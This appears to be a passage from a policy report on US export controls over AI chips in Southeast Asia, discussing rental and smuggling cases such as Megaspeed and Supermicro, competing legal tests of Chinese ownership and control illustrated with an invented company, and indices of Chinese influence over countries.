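The best-documented rental was in Malaysia. Fortune (2025), relaying a Wall Street Journal report, says Chinese engineers flew there in March 2025 with hard drives full of data. They planned to build AI models on Nvidia chips in Malaysian data centers and take the finished models back to China.

The company had also used a subsidiary, registered in Singapore, to sign its earlier rental agreement, according to Tom's Hardware. When Singapore tightened its controls, the Malaysian data center operator asked its customer to register a company in Malaysia instead, to avoid scrutiny. That request suggests the operator knew where the customer came from.

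Avoiding scrutiny was not necessarily illegal. The customer's subsidiary rented the machines rather than bought them, so the parent test for sales wouldn't ordinarily have applied, and the control on rentals was still more than a year away. Malaysia's trade ministry said in June 2025 that it was checking whether anyone had broken Malaysian law.

No one has published a credible estimate of how much computing power Chinese companies rent in Southeast Asia. Epoch AI leaves rentals out of its smuggling figures. Its *AI Chip Owners* database also misses them because it tracks who owns the world's AI chips, and most leading AI developers don't own the chips they use. Rentals appear only in private contracts and operators' billing systems. License applications under the November 2026 rule should give BIS its first systematic look at large rentals, but outsiders probably won't see the totals.

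Smuggling is the most researched channel, but the evidence doesn't show that it is the largest. It has been studied more because prosecutors bring smuggling cases and smugglers leave traces in two countries' customs records. Rentals were mostly legal, so nobody had a reason to count them.

### Megaspeed

Megaspeed, a cloud computing company based in Singapore, is the largest case in the region. Bloomberg, as quoted by Epoch AI, reported that Megaspeed imported at least $4.6 billion of Nvidia hardware, containing at least 136,000 AI chips, between its founding in 2023 and November 2025. When Nvidia checked Megaspeed's sites, it found machines equivalent to about 86,000 chips.

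The suspicion of smuggling comes largely from the difference of 50,000 chips. The discrepancy is serious, but the missing chips aren't necessarily in China. Some could have been in storage or on their way to a data center. Megaspeed could also have sold some to another company in Malaysia, a sale that at the time required no US license if the buyer had no Chinese parent. Epoch AI's model allows for the possibility that none reached China.

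US officials have confirmed that they are investigating Megaspeed but have not announced any conclusions. The Straits Times' *US releases details of Megaspeed probe, says investigation began in 2024* (2026) reports a joint statement by the Commerce and Justice departments on November 16. Commerce opened the case in 2024 after noticing possible diversion. In May 2025 it asked Nvidia for records of sales to Megaspeed, and in June Nvidia stopped selling to the company. Also in June, US agents and Singaporean officers inspected Megaspeed in person and interviewed its chief executive. The Justice Department then took the lead in a criminal investigation, which is still open.

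Singapore police looked into suspected false declarations over server purchases and found insufficient evidence that Megaspeed's former chief executive had committed an offense. But they warned her for knowingly giving inaccurate information that played down her role in the company, and Singapore has barred her from returning. Police are still investigating Megaspeed and six other people. Megaspeed says she left in August 2025 and that its business is "legitimate and lawful".

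The US has put seven companies in the Megaspeed group on the Entity List, but it can do that without proving a crime in court, so the listing doesn't settle whether the group broke the law. Some members of Congress also doubt that officials pursued the case properly. According to EconoTimes' *U.S. Tightens AI Chip Access Rules as Lawmakers Probe Megaspeed Case* (2026), senior House Democrats asked the Commerce Department for records by December 1, including any that show whether someone had halted the inquiry.

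Megaspeed also shows why the channels need separate names. If it shipped 50,000 chips to China, that was smuggling. If a Chinese company secretly owned it, all 136,000 chips might have been purchases by a subsidiary. If it kept the chips in Malaysia and rented them to Chinese customers, those were rentals. Investigators would need different evidence for each, and only smuggling could leave chips missing.

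### The Bangkok company and the Supermicro case

In May 2026, US authorities publicly accused a Bangkok company connected with Thailand's national AI program of helping to divert Nvidia-powered servers. According to Fulcrum, the servers were worth billions of dollars and the alleged recipients were Chinese companies, including Alibaba. Fulcrum reports no charge against the Bangkok company and no court ruling. Its description of the recipients as Chinese companies leaves open whether all the servers went to China.

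The description resembles the Supermicro case, in which prosecutors charged three people in March 2026 over $2.5 billion worth of servers. According to Epoch AI, the indictment says that employees of the server maker sold the servers to a front company, identified only as "Company-1", and that most of the servers then went to China through brokers. If the Bangkok company is Company-1, the two cases involve the same servers, and adding their totals would count billions of dollars twice. Neither Fulcrum nor Epoch AI links the Bangkok company to Company-1, though Epoch AI says that Company-1 and Megaspeed appear to be different companies.

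The $2.5 billion figure that news reports tend to use is the value of everything Supermicro's employees allegedly sold to Company-1. In the indictment, prosecutors explicitly trace only $510 million worth of those goods to China, all of it in April and May 2025. Based on the rest of the indictment, Epoch AI assumes that at least half of the $2.5 billion worth reached China.

Chen (2026) reports in *Supermicro smuggling probes reportedly push Nvidia to tighten AI server checks further* that prosecutors in the Taiwanese port city of Keelung have since detained someone in connection with the case. Chen attributes the smuggling to Chinese buyers such as Alibaba and Tencent that will pay almost any price for AI servers. If so, a license requirement that only makes smuggling more expensive may not reduce it much.

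### A seizure at Kuala Lumpur airport

Customs officers occasionally catch a shipment on its way out. On October 15, 2026, Malaysian officers stopped 30 servers with AI chips at Kuala Lumpur International Airport. Fortune's *Malaysia intercepted $12.2 million shipment of servers with AI chips* (2026) says the servers had been falsely declared as electric components. They were in transit from one Asian country to another.

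Officials have not named the destination, so it may not have been China, according to *Malaysia seized $12 million in AI servers* (Popular AI, 2026). They have not named the buyer or the maker of the chips either. So far they allege only a false declaration and a missing permit.

This one seizure was worth almost as much as all 50 shipments that C4ADS found in three years of records. The $3.2 billion gap between the Chinese and Malaysian trade figures is more than 260 times the seizure's value.

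### Which licenses would have applied

Each of these cases can be used to test the four license designs. The country design here is the November 2026 list. The size design requires a license for any buyer of more than 26.9 million TPP a year, the allowance in the AI Diffusion Rule. The owner design is the parent test, and the use design is the control on renting more than 12 million TPP to Chinese companies. The comparison assumes that BIS was enforcing each design at the time, and it covers the first sale to a buyer in Southeast Asia, since shipping the chips on to China already required a license.

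A dishonest buyer has to deceive the licensing agencies under a rule based on country or size, but only the seller under a rule based on owner or use.

Very large orders may be harder to get past the agencies. According to the Supermicro indictment, Company-1 "did not have the capacity to store or use" the servers it was buying. An official who asked for its electricity contract might have noticed this. But checks on large orders may still fail. Epoch AI's list of alleged smuggling includes a $120 million order that was big enough to trigger a mandatory inspection by Nvidia.

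The operator in the Malaysian rental might not have had to lie to get a license under a country rule. It could have applied for the license before it had any Chinese customers, described its plans honestly, and rented the servers to Chinese customers a year later.

For the airport seizure, the table assumes that each of the 30 servers held eight B200s, or about 8.6 million TPP in all.

| Case | Country | Size | Owner | Use | Could false information have got a license? |
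|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Megaspeed's chips in Malaysia | Yes | Yes | Only if its ultimate parent was Chinese | Only if it rented enough to Chinese companies | Possibly, but a later count could expose missing chips |
| Company-1 in the Supermicro case | Yes, if in a listed country | Yes | Only if its ultimate parent was Chinese | No, if the servers were going to China | Possibly, but it allegedly had no room for the servers |
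| Bangkok company | Yes, if the servers went to Thailand | Yes | Only if its ultimate parent was Chinese | Only if the servers stayed abroad for Chinese users | Possibly, by naming false users in Thailand |
| Openly Chinese subsidiary in Malaysia | Yes | Yes, for a large order | Yes | Yes, above 12 million TPP | Only by hiding its parent |
| Rental to the Chinese engineers' company | Yes, when the operator bought the servers | Only if the operator bought enough | No, because the Chinese company didn't buy the chips | Yes, above 12 million TPP | Yes, and under a country rule perhaps without lying |
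| Servers seized at Kuala Lumpur airport | No, if Malaysia was only a transit point | No, unless the buyer had other orders | Only if the buyer or its parent was Chinese | Unknown | Possibly, but someone who hides servers from customs may not apply at all |

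## Defining Chinese corporate influence over a buyer

A license rule based on ownership would have covered several of the buyers in these cases only if they had a Chinese ultimate parent, and a company with several shareholders may not have a parent. US law contains other tests of Chinese ownership and control, which Congress and federal agencies wrote for sanctions, investment, battery subsidies, tax credits and telecom licenses. BIS could use any of them for AI chips, but a company that counts as Chinese under one test may not under another.

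An invented company, Merbau Compute, shows how much they differ. Merbau is registered and headquartered in Singapore. A private company in Hangzhou owns 30 percent of it, a Hangzhou investment fund owns 22 percent, and four Malaysian founders own the other 48 percent, 12 percent each. Merbau got 40 percent of its loans from a Chinese bank and rents most of its servers to a Chinese AI company. It wants 2,000 H100s for a data center in Johor.

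The supplier needs a license because Malaysia is on the five-country list and Merbau has neither a headquarters nor an ultimate parent in the United States. But BIS will probably treat the application more harshly if it regards Merbau as Chinese. If Merbau built in Frankfurt instead and had no Chinese customers there, only its ownership could trigger a license requirement. It probably wouldn't under the existing headquarters test, since neither Chinese shareholder has a majority.

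### Direct, indirect and aggregate ownership

Most of the tests depend on a percentage that can be calculated in more than one way. Suppose the Hangzhou city government owns 60 percent of the fund and 20 percent of the Hangzhou company, and a rule depends on how much of Merbau the Chinese state owns.

The city owns nothing directly, because its name isn't on Merbau's share register. It owns part of Merbau indirectly, through the fund and the company, and its aggregate ownership is the sum of those two holdings. The obvious method is to multiply along each chain and add the results:

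(60% × 22%) + (20% × 30%) = 13.2% + 6% = 19.2%

The Department of Energy's *Interpretation of Foreign Entity of Concern* (2024) uses a different method, on the grounds that a majority owner can direct everything its subsidiary does. It attributes a subsidiary's whole holding to an owner of 50 percent or more, and multiplies only smaller stakes. The city's stake is then the fund's full 22 percent plus 6 percent, or 28 percent.

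The Treasury's sanctions office uses a third method, which BIS adopted in 2025. It also credits a company's majority owner with all of that company's holding, but it ignores any ownership chain that runs through a minority stake, so the city has 22 percent. With a 25 percent threshold, the city would control Merbau under the Energy Department's method but not under the other two. A rule that sets a percentage therefore also needs to specify how to calculate ownership.

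### Half the shares

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) has written a 50 percent ownership test for export controls but isn't applying it. Until 2025, an Entity List entry covered only the named company and its branches. A listed company could register a new subsidiary and keep buying until BIS found and listed the subsidiary. *Expansion of End-User Controls to Cover Affiliates of Certain Listed Entities* (2025), known as the Affiliates Rule, extended the restrictions to any foreign company "owned, directly or indirectly, individually or in aggregate, 50 percent or more" by listed companies.

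"In aggregate" means that separate owners' stakes are added together. In BIS's example, one listed company owns 35 percent of a third company and another owns 15 percent, so the restrictions apply to the third company. They also apply to a fourth company, half of which the third owns, although multiplying the stakes would give the listed companies only 25 percent of it.

The Affiliates Rule took effect on September 29, 2025. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) suspended it six weeks later, in November, as part of a trade truce with China. BIS's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) continues the suspension until January 10, 2027. The suspension matters less for AI chips than for other goods, because the headquarters test already covers a Chinese company's subsidiaries whether or not the parent is on a list.

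As written, the Affiliates Rule would cover Merbau only if both of its Chinese shareholders were on the Entity List. BIS could add up stakes the same way but count every owner headquartered in China, whether or not they are on the Entity List, which would make Merbau 52 percent Chinese. But Merbau could avoid the rule if the fund sold 3 percent of the company to the founders. The Hangzhou company would still be the largest shareholder, and Merbau would not have to change how it operates.

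BIS chose 50 percent because exporters already use that figure for sanctions, and it asked for comments on whether the threshold should be lower. It can still list a company by name if the company falls below the threshold. It treats a significant minority stake or a shared board member as a red flag that the seller has to look into.

Congress used the same threshold in the Comprehensive Outbound Investment National Security Act of December 2025, which restricts American investment in certain Chinese technology companies. The act covers companies "owned in the aggregate, directly or indirectly, 50 percent or more" by the Chinese state or certain Chinese entities, as quoted in Mondaq's *2026 NDAA Updates to Outbound Investment Rule*. Merbau's 52 percent would probably meet that part of the definition. The act omits an older test that counted companies if half or more of their revenue, income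 or spending was attributable to Chinese affiliates, according to Skadden's *US Treasury’s ‘Reverse CFIUS’ Authority Is Codified and Some Restrictions Are Clarified* (2026).

The act also covers companies "subject to the direction or control" of Chinese entities, as Pillsbury notes, or of members of the Communist Party's Central Committee. Sidley's *The Comprehensive Outbound Investment National Security Act of 2025 Updates* (2026) points out that Congress left "direction" and "control" for the Treasury to define. If the Treasury reads "direction" broadly, Merbau's bank or main customer could affect whether the act covers Merbau, even after the fund sells its 3 percent.

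The Department of the Treasury's *Outbound Investment Security Program Regulations* (2026), proposed in October, would carry out the act and is open for comment until December 7. BIS could reuse the final definitions, but they may suit investors better than chip sellers. An American investor normally sees a company's full list of shareholders before investing, while a server maker may have little more than a purchase order. The existing investment program also handles few cases, with about 100 notifications in its first 21 months.

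### A quarter of the shares, held by the state

The Energy Department's test comes from a law on battery subsidies that discourages the use of materials from a "foreign entity of concern". A company counts as one if it is incorporated or has its main place of business in China, or if the Chinese government holds at least 25 percent of its "board seats, voting rights, or equity interest, with each metric evaluated independently". A government with 20 percent of the votes, 10 percent of the shares and 15 percent of the board seats is therefore treated as holding 20 percent, not 45.

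The department defines the government broadly, to include cities and provinces, state-owned companies, the Communist Party, and senior officials, current or retired, along with their close relatives. But it doesn't count private Chinese shareholders. For example, under the Department of Energy's *Interpretive Guidance on Foreign Entities of Concern* (2024), an American subsidiary wholly owned by a private Chinese company is not an entity of concern. Merbau would be one if the city of Hangzhou had the holdings described above, but not if all its Chinese shareholders were private.

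That distinction is wrong for AI chips. The Energy Department wanted to let battery production move to the United States and friendly countries, even under Chinese owners, but BIS's chip rules restrict private Chinese AI companies as much as state-owned ones.

The 25 percent figure could still be useful with a different set of owners. One commenter objected that a company could escape the rule by reducing the Chinese government's stake to 24.9 percent. The department replied that diluting the government's control in this way would be desirable. That reply makes sense if the aim is to reduce Chinese ownership of battery companies, but it is weaker for chips, because an owner with 24.9 percent can misuse a shipment about as easily as one with 25 percent.

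The US arms export regulations presume that foreigners control a company if they hold at least 25 percent of its votes, unless one American holds at least as much. BIS could adapt this by presuming Chinese control at 25 percent unless one non-Chinese shareholder holds at least as much. Merbau would then be presumed Chinese-controlled, because the Hangzhou company holds 30 percent and no founder holds more than 12 percent. If one founder held all 48 percent of the founders' shares, the presumption would not apply. This test is closer to how power among shareholders works, but it doesn't account for four founders who always vote together and so have as much power as one founder with 48 percent.

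### Fifteen percent of the debt

The tax law of July 2025 denies some energy tax credits to companies with close ties to China. Its restrictions are based on a category called "specified foreign entities." Third Way's *The Senate’s Foreign Entities of Concern Provisions Are a Major Concern*, written while the bill was in the Senate, lists in this category companies headquartered in China, Chinese citizens, and businesses at least half owned by them. A company loses credits as a "foreign-influenced entity" if one specified foreign entity owns at least 25 percent of it, or several together own at least 40 percent. It can also lose them because of who appoints its board members or senior officers, or because of certain payments.

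A borrower could also fall into the category if specified foreign entities hold 15 percent or more of its debt, according to the newsletter Tax Equity News. The Hangzhou company's 30 percent stake puts Merbau over the ownership limit. Even if both Chinese shareholders sold all their shares, Merbau would still be over the debt limit until it replaced most of the Chinese bank's loan.

A loan gives the lender some influence, but that influence is hard to express as a percentage. A bank that holds 15 percent of a healthy company's debt usually can't tell the company whom to sell to. The bank has much more power if the company can't repay, or if the loan contract requires the bank's consent to large decisions. Chinese banks also lend to many ordinary businesses in Southeast Asia. When commenters asked the Energy Department to count Chinese state loans and subsidies, it declined because it hadn't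 found a line clear enough for companies to apply.

Experience with tax credits suggests that the department was right to hesitate. Tax Equity News describes borrowers asking their lenders to confirm that they aren't specified foreign entities, a term with a five-part definition. The government issued its first guidance in February 2026, according to Holland & Knight's *Treasury Department And IRS Release Prohibited Foreign Entity Guidance* (2026). By the end of April, the New York State Bar Association Tax Section had asked for more in its *Report on Notice 2026-15* (2026). Tax lawyers deal with these questions on projects that last for years, while a server distributor in Penang would have to answer them for each new customer.

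### "Jurisdiction or direction"

The broadest test concerns governments and people that the Commerce Department has named as foreign adversaries, including China with Hong Kong and Macau. It covers anyone "owned by, controlled by, or subject to the jurisdiction or direction of" one of them. The department uses the phrase to decide which foreign technology it can review and block, under the Department of Commerce's *Securing the Information and Communications Technology and Services Supply Chain* (2024). The phrase covers four groups:

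- people and companies acting "at the order, request, or under the direction or control" of an adversary, or of someone an adversary directs or mostly finances
- citizens of an adversary country who are not US citizens or permanent residents
- companies with their headquarters, main place of business or legal registration in an adversary country
- companies anywhere that an adversary, or anyone in the first three groups, owns or controls

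Control means the power "to determine, direct, or decide important matters affecting an entity", even if nobody uses it. The power can come from shares, board seats, contracts, informal agreements or a golden share, which gives a small investor unusual rights such as a veto. The Department of Commerce's *Definitions* refers to "a majority or a dominant minority" of the votes but gives no percentage.

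The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates telecom companies, sets the threshold for a dominant minority at 10 percent in *Protecting Our Communications Networks by Promoting Transparency Regarding Foreign Adversary Control* (2026), and counts equity as well as votes. FDD had asked for 5 percent and a technology trade group for 50. Both of Merbau's Chinese shareholders are above 10 percent, so Merbau would have to show by "clear and convincing evidence" that neither has real power over it. Under the Commerce Department's version, a 30 percent stake looks dominant beside four founders with 12 percent each, but Merbau's lawyers would point out that the founders hold 48 percent together.

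Read literally, the first group could include Merbau if the Chinese state provides most of its main customer's funding, because a data center runs programs at its customers' request. The Commerce Department probably didn't intend that, but a nervous seller might not want to rely on the department's intent.

Even so, the FCC refused to extend its definition to "influence", the word used in the 2020 definition of a trusted supplier. SentinelOne, a cybersecurity company, wanted the definition to include commercial dependence and economic coercion. The FCC answered that "every major global company" is subject to the Chinese government's influence, and that not all of them are a threat. The same objection applies to chips, because a test of influence alone would cover Nvidia.

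### A dominant customer

None of the share-based tests counts the Chinese AI company that rents most of Merbau's servers, although Merbau may depend on it more than on either Chinese shareholder. The Energy Department has a test that could be adapted to this. It treats a contract as giving a Chinese company "effective control" of battery production if that company can do any of the following:

- decide how much to produce, or when
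- decide who may buy or use the output
- keep everyone but its own staff out of the site
- be the only one allowed to run, maintain or repair critical equipment

If Merbau's customer rents 80 percent of the servers, but Merbau runs them, controls access to the building and rents the rest to whomever it likes, they have an ordinary contract between a supplier and a large customer. If the customer's own engineers run the machines and Merbau needs the customer's permission to let anyone else in, Merbau is closer to a landlord, and the customer is the real buyer.

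The remote-access control covers a rental this large whatever the contract says. But the contract could affect how BIS reviews the application, because BIS's policy is more lenient on rentals than on sales to Chinese companies. A seller can ask to see the contract, and a refusal would also give the seller some information about the customer.

### Merbau under each test

The table assumes that BIS applied each test to chip buyers and counted ownership by any Chinese company, except where the test covers only state ownership.

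| Test | Covers Merbau? | Can a seller check it? | Merbau's easiest way out | Harmless companies covered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Headquarters or ultimate parent | Probably not | Usually | None needed | Few |
| 50 percent, all Chinese owners together | Yes, at 52 percent | Yes, if the share register is honest | The fund sells 3 percent | Some, such as joint ventures with local customers |
| 25 percent held by the Chinese state | Only if the state owns enough of the shareholders | Often not, because of the fund | The fund replaces its state investors | Some, with passive state investors |
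| 25 percent, unless a non-Chinese shareholder has as much | Yes, at 30 percent | Yes, if the share register is honest | The founders put their shares in one holding company | Some, with passive minority investors |
| 15 percent of debt | Yes, at 40 percent | Only by asking the buyer and its lenders | It borrows elsewhere | Many |
| "Jurisdiction or direction", with the 10 percent threshold | Yes, twice | Shares yes, informal control no | Both shareholders drop below 10 percent | Many |
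| Effective control by contract | Depends on the contract | Yes, if the buyer shows the contract | It rewrites the contract | Few |

Most ways to avoid the definition require only a lawyer and a few weeks. Reducing both shareholders' stakes to below 10 percent is harder because someone would have to buy at least 32 percent of the company.

### What a seller can find out

A server maker in Taiwan can buy a Singaporean company's profile from the government registry for a small fee. The profile lists the registered shareholders, so the seller would learn about the 30, 22 and 48 percent stakes within minutes. Finding out who owns or invests in those shareholders takes longer. The Hangzhou company's shareholders may be in Chinese public records, but the fund's investors probably aren't, especially if the fund is registered somewhere like the Cayman Islands.

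Singapore and Malaysia require companies to record their beneficial owners, the people who ultimately own or control them. The authorities can see these records, but ordinary sellers can't. The main ownership thresholds are more than 25 percent in Singapore and 20 percent in Malaysia, so under a US rule with a 10 percent threshold, sellers would have to find owners whom local law may not require anyone to record.

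The Affiliates Rule handles missing information sensibly. A seller that knows a buyer has a listed owner has "an affirmative duty to determine the percentage of ownership". If the seller can't determine it, it must get a license or find an applicable exception. The license application must explain how the seller tried to find the percentage and why it failed. If BIS establishes that the listed owners hold less than half of the buyer, it returns the application and says no license was needed. The hard cases therefore go to an agency with access to intelligence, although they add to its workload.

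The amount of work this would create is uncertain. BIS expected the Affiliates Rule to produce only 245 more license applications a year. Kharon, a company that sells ownership screening, found that a 50 percent rule would cover thousands of additional subsidiaries, few of them on any government list. Both could be right, since many subsidiaries never order controlled American goods and many sellers would rather refuse a customer than apply for a license. The seller has to investigate only if it knows the buyer has at least one listed owner, so a careful smuggler will try to hide any listed owners from the seller.

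### Nominee owners

A nominee holds shares in their own name on someone else's behalf. Suppose one of Merbau's Malaysian founders holds 12 percent for the Hangzhou company. The Hangzhou company's real stake is then 42 percent, and Chinese owners have 64 percent in all. If the fund sells its 3 percent to another founder, the share register will show 49 percent Chinese ownership, but the true figure will be 61 percent.

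A Chinese owner can hide a stake in a buyer behind a nominee, and the seller never sees the agreement between them. A lower ownership threshold doesn't solve this, because a nominee can hide a 10 percent stake as easily as a 50 percent one. Better legal wording doesn't solve it either, because the Commerce Department's definition already includes "formal or informal arrangements to act in concert", which would cover many nominee agreements.

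Payments are harder to disguise than registered ownership. At about $25,000 a chip, Merbau's order costs $50 million. A seller can ask what each founder paid for their shares, who guaranteed the loans, who can dismiss the chief executive, and who would get the servers if Merbau closed. Founders often receive shares for their work, so a founder who paid nothing isn't necessarily a nominee. But if that founder doesn't work there either, the shareholding needs explaining. Testing the suspicion that a Chinese company secretly owned Megaspeed would require the same kind of evidence.

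### Minority stakes held by funds

Ownership percentages are least reliable for investment funds. The Energy Department's method assumes that whoever owns most of a subsidiary directs it, but a fund's manager, not its investors, usually chooses its investments and votes its shares. A Chinese pension fund might provide 60 percent of the money in a fund with a Singaporean manager and have no say over Merbau. In another fund, a manager in Hangzhou who provided 1 percent of the money might make every decision. A test based on equity gets both cases wrong, so a rule for chips should require checking who manages the fund.

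The difference between equity and votes also matters for large companies. In January 2022, China's Tencent reduced its stake in the Singaporean internet company Sea to 18.7 percent and its voting power to less than 10 percent. The FCC's version of the test counts equity, so it would treat a stake like that as Chinese control unless the company proved otherwise, while a test based on votes alone probably wouldn't. Chinese investors have stakes in many of Southeast Asia's technology companies, so a low equity threshold would cover much of the industry.

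### Companies that move to Singapore

A Chinese company can also escape the existing headquarters test by moving its headquarters and top holding company to Singapore. If the founders hold their shares personally, a 50 percent ownership test that counts only companies as owners would not cover it either.

The Energy Department borrowed a useful idea from *Hertz Corp. v. Friend*, a 2010 Supreme Court case which held that a company's principal place of business is its "nerve center", where its officers direct and coordinate its work. An office with a receptionist is not enough. If Merbau's chief executive, finance director and head of engineering all worked in Hangzhou, its headquarters would be in Hangzhou even if its letterhead gave another address. A seller can partly check this from staff profiles, meetings and the addresses on contracts. BIS could adopt this definition for the existing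 test without changing any threshold.

Some companies really do move out of China, though, and a rule has to specify how to treat them. The AI company Manus moved from China to Singapore in 2025, and Meta agreed to buy it that December. In January 2026, China's commerce ministry said it would examine whether the deal complied with Chinese laws on export controls and foreign investment. So moving its nerve center doesn't necessarily free a company from Chinese government control. But if the United States treated every such company as Chinese forever, founders who wanted to leave China's control would have less reason to try. A reasonable compromise would be to keep treating a company as Chinese for a set period after it moves, unless it shows sooner that its managers, technology and money have moved too.

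### Founders born in China

Suppose one of Merbau's founders was born in Fujian and later became a Malaysian citizen. China doesn't recognize dual nationality, and under Chinese law, citizens who settle abroad and take another nationality lose their Chinese one. The "jurisdiction or direction" test depends on citizenship, so it would treat this founder like any other Malaysian. A founder who had kept Chinese citizenship and was only a permanent resident of Malaysia would count as Chinese, and their 12 percent would be enough for Merbau to be covered under the FCC's threshold.

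TP-Link, a router maker with Chinese roots and headquarters in California, asked the FCC to exempt Chinese citizens who live in the United States or have applied to stay. The FCC refused because Chinese law requires citizens, wherever they are, to help the country's intelligence services. This reason is serious, but it applies equally to Chinese citizens with US permanent residence, whom the definition exempts. The legal duty also doesn't show whether a particular person has ever been asked to help or would agree to.

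The larger danger is that sellers who face penalties for honest mistakes, and can't see who is behind a company, may start to treat a Chinese name as a warning sign. About three-quarters of Singapore's residents and more than a fifth of Malaysia's citizens are ethnically Chinese, most of them from families that have lived there for generations. Suspecting them all would be unjust, and it wouldn't stop smugglers, who can hire nominees of any background. A US senator made a similar mistake at a Senate hearing in January 2024, when he kept asking TikTok's chief executive, Shou Zi Chew, about Chinese citizenship and Communist Party membership after Chew had said he was Singaporean.

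BIS could reduce this risk by telling sellers which facts matter, such as citizenship, who provided the money and who can give orders, and by stating that names, languages and birthplaces don't matter. It could also say that the test applies to owners, not staff. The trade group that wanted a 50 percent threshold feared that the FCC's definition would push companies to sort employees by citizenship. The FCC answered that employing a Chinese citizen doesn't put a company under Chinese control.

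### Matching the threshold to the consequence

The FCC can use a 10 percent threshold because its rule only requires companies to report their ties, and those that are unsure must answer yes. A harmless company loses only some time filling out a form. If BIS presumed denial of chip licenses at the same threshold, a Singaporean hospital group with a 12 percent Chinese investor would be treated the same as a subsidiary of a Hangzhou laboratory.

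The best of these tests for so severe a consequence is whether owners headquartered in China together hold 50 percent or more of the buyer. Sellers already add up stakes this way for sanctions, and doing so catches companies that have no Chinese parent only because two Chinese shareholders split the ownership. Buyers could easily evade the test by keeping Chinese ownership at 49 percent, so a 25 percent Chinese stake with no larger shareholder should at least oblige the seller to investigate further, and to apply for a license if it can't get answers. BIS can weigh loans, customers' contracts and founders' citizenship when it reviews an application, because it can demand documents and consult intelligence agencies, while a distributor can't do either and would probably have to guess.

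## Defining Chinese political influence over a country

BIS can judge whether Chinese owners control a company buying chips by starting from the percentage of shares they hold. Countries have no shareholders, so the United States would need another kind of evidence to treat Malaysia, for example, as untrusted because of Chinese influence over its government, and Malaysia would ask to see that evidence.

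BIS has not yet tried to define Chinese political influence over a country. It named five countries in November 2026 because of the risk of diversion, without claiming that China influences their governments. Diversion risk and Chinese influence are easy to confuse. A rule for "untrusted" destinations could use any of four kinds of criteria: a country's legal status on existing US lists, its alignment with the United States, a published measure of Chinese influence, or its conduct toward smugglers.

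### Embargoes and adversary lists

Legal status is the easiest criterion to defend because another part of the government has already made the decision and exporters can look it up. BIS could use the arms embargo list (D:5) or the Commerce Department's list of foreign adversaries, which names China, Russia, Iran and a few others.

No country in Southeast Asia except Burma is on either list. A rule based on them would therefore cover no friendly state in the region but would also miss Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand and Vietnam, where most of the public evidence of diversion comes from. The lists identify countries that the United States considers hostile or has embargoed for some other reason, not countries that a hostile government strongly influences. Cambodia left the embargo list in November 2025, although one of the main rankings of Chinese influence puts it second in the world.

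### Treaties, control regimes and Pax Silica

The United States could instead trust countries that have joined it in an agreement or group. The oldest test of this kind is a defense treaty. The Philippines has one (U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, *Crossroads of Competition*, 2025), and Thailand is an ally under a 1954 pact. A treaty test would clear both, but BIS put Thailand on its list anyway. That seems right, because a 1954 promise to resist communist armies has little bearing on what happens to chips stored in Bangkok.

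Membership in an export control regime seems more relevant. The main regime is the Wassenaar Arrangement, in which some forty countries coordinate their controls on arms and on goods with military uses. No Southeast Asian country belongs to it, but Russia does. If only Wassenaar members could count as trusted, Singapore and the Philippines would be untrusted, while Russia would be trusted unless another test excluded it.

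The newest candidate is Pax Silica, a State Department initiative to secure the supply chain for AI, from minerals to chips and data centers. One of its stated aims is to "reduce coercive dependencies", and the Asia Society (2026) notes that this heavily implies China is the coercive party. Seven countries, including Singapore, signed the initiative's declaration at its launch in December 2025, and there were 25 signatories by August 2026, according to ITIF (2026), a Washington think tank on technology policy. The Philippines joined in April 2026. Singapore and the Philippines were the only Southeast Asian members as of late June, according to The National's *US expands Pax Silica consortium's AI footprint* (2026).

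Singapore's digital ministry, MDDI (2025), describes the declaration as non-binding. It commits signatories to cooperation and investment, so a country could meet every commitment without inspecting any server shipments. BIS evidently didn't regard signing as a guarantee, because it put Singapore on the five-country list eleven months after Singapore signed. The members also include Kazakhstan, which is in a region where BIS began requiring licenses in 2023, partly because of diversion to China.

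Pax Silica is politically sensitive in the Philippines, too. The Star's *No Pax Silica signing during Trump’s Manila visit* (2026) calls the initiative controversial and reports that President Marcos and the US ambassador confirmed there would be no signing during President Trump's November visit. It is unclear what remained to be signed seven months after the Philippines joined.

Using membership as a test would also make membership less informative. If signing a non-binding declaration exempted a country from chip licensing requirements, most governments in the region would presumably sign it.

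### How an influence index works

Several research groups have tried to measure influence itself. The *Southeast Asia Influence Index* (Patton, Sato and Yaacob, 2025), published by the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, is the most detailed attempt for this region. It compares ten outside powers across eleven countries, using 60 indicators such as imports, foreign investment, arms sales, leaders' visits, students abroad and direct flights.

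They convert each indicator to a scale from 0 to 100 and combine the indicators into five measures. A power's overall score is the weighted average of the five. For Southeast Asia as a whole, China and the United States score as follows.

| Measure | Weight | China | United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| Economic relationships | 1.5 | 93.4 | 54.7 |
| Defense networks | 1 | 30.3 | 91.9 |
| Cultural influence | 1 | 46.7 | 56.6 |
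| Diplomatic influence | 0.5 | 77.9 | 54.5 |
| Regional engagement | 0.25 | 87.0 | 64.1 |
| **Overall** | | **65** | **64** |

The weights add up to 4.25, so China's score is

(1.5 × 93.4 + 30.3 + 46.7 + 0.5 × 77.9 + 0.25 × 87.0) ÷ 4.25 = 65.4

and the same calculation gives the United States 64.4. China's lead depends on the extra weight for economics, which Patton and her colleagues justify by the importance of trade and investment in the region. If economics had a weight of 1, like defense and culture, the United States would lead by 65.7 to 61.6. Either weight is reasonable for a research project. A regulator who had to explain to Indonesia why its status depended on the difference between 1 and 1.5 would have a harder time.

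Some results are less fragile. In Malaysia, China leads the United States by 15 points. China's score is about 60 percent higher than the US score in Cambodia and about 150 percent higher in Laos, although Thailand and Vietnam also have a lot of influence there. The United States leads in only two of the countries, the Philippines and Singapore. In the Lowy Institute's *Singapore* profile, the United States ranks first for defense and culture, while China leads in economics and diplomacy.

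The index measures the means of influence. Patton and colleagues define influence as a "capacity" to affect another country's behavior without force, and write that links such as trade and visits "do not, by themselves, cause a country to change its behaviour". They argue that the absence of links is more informative, because a power with no links to a country almost certainly has no influence over it. An absence of links could help a regulator clear a country, but not in Southeast Asia, where China has a substantial presence nearly everywhere.

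A chip rule depends on whether Malaysian customs officers would let servers go to Shenzhen because Beijing wanted them to, which is a much narrower question. None of the 60 indicators comes close to measuring this. Tourist arrivals and film imports may partly reflect China's standing in Malaysia, but they are a poor reason to delay a hospital's servers.

### The China Index

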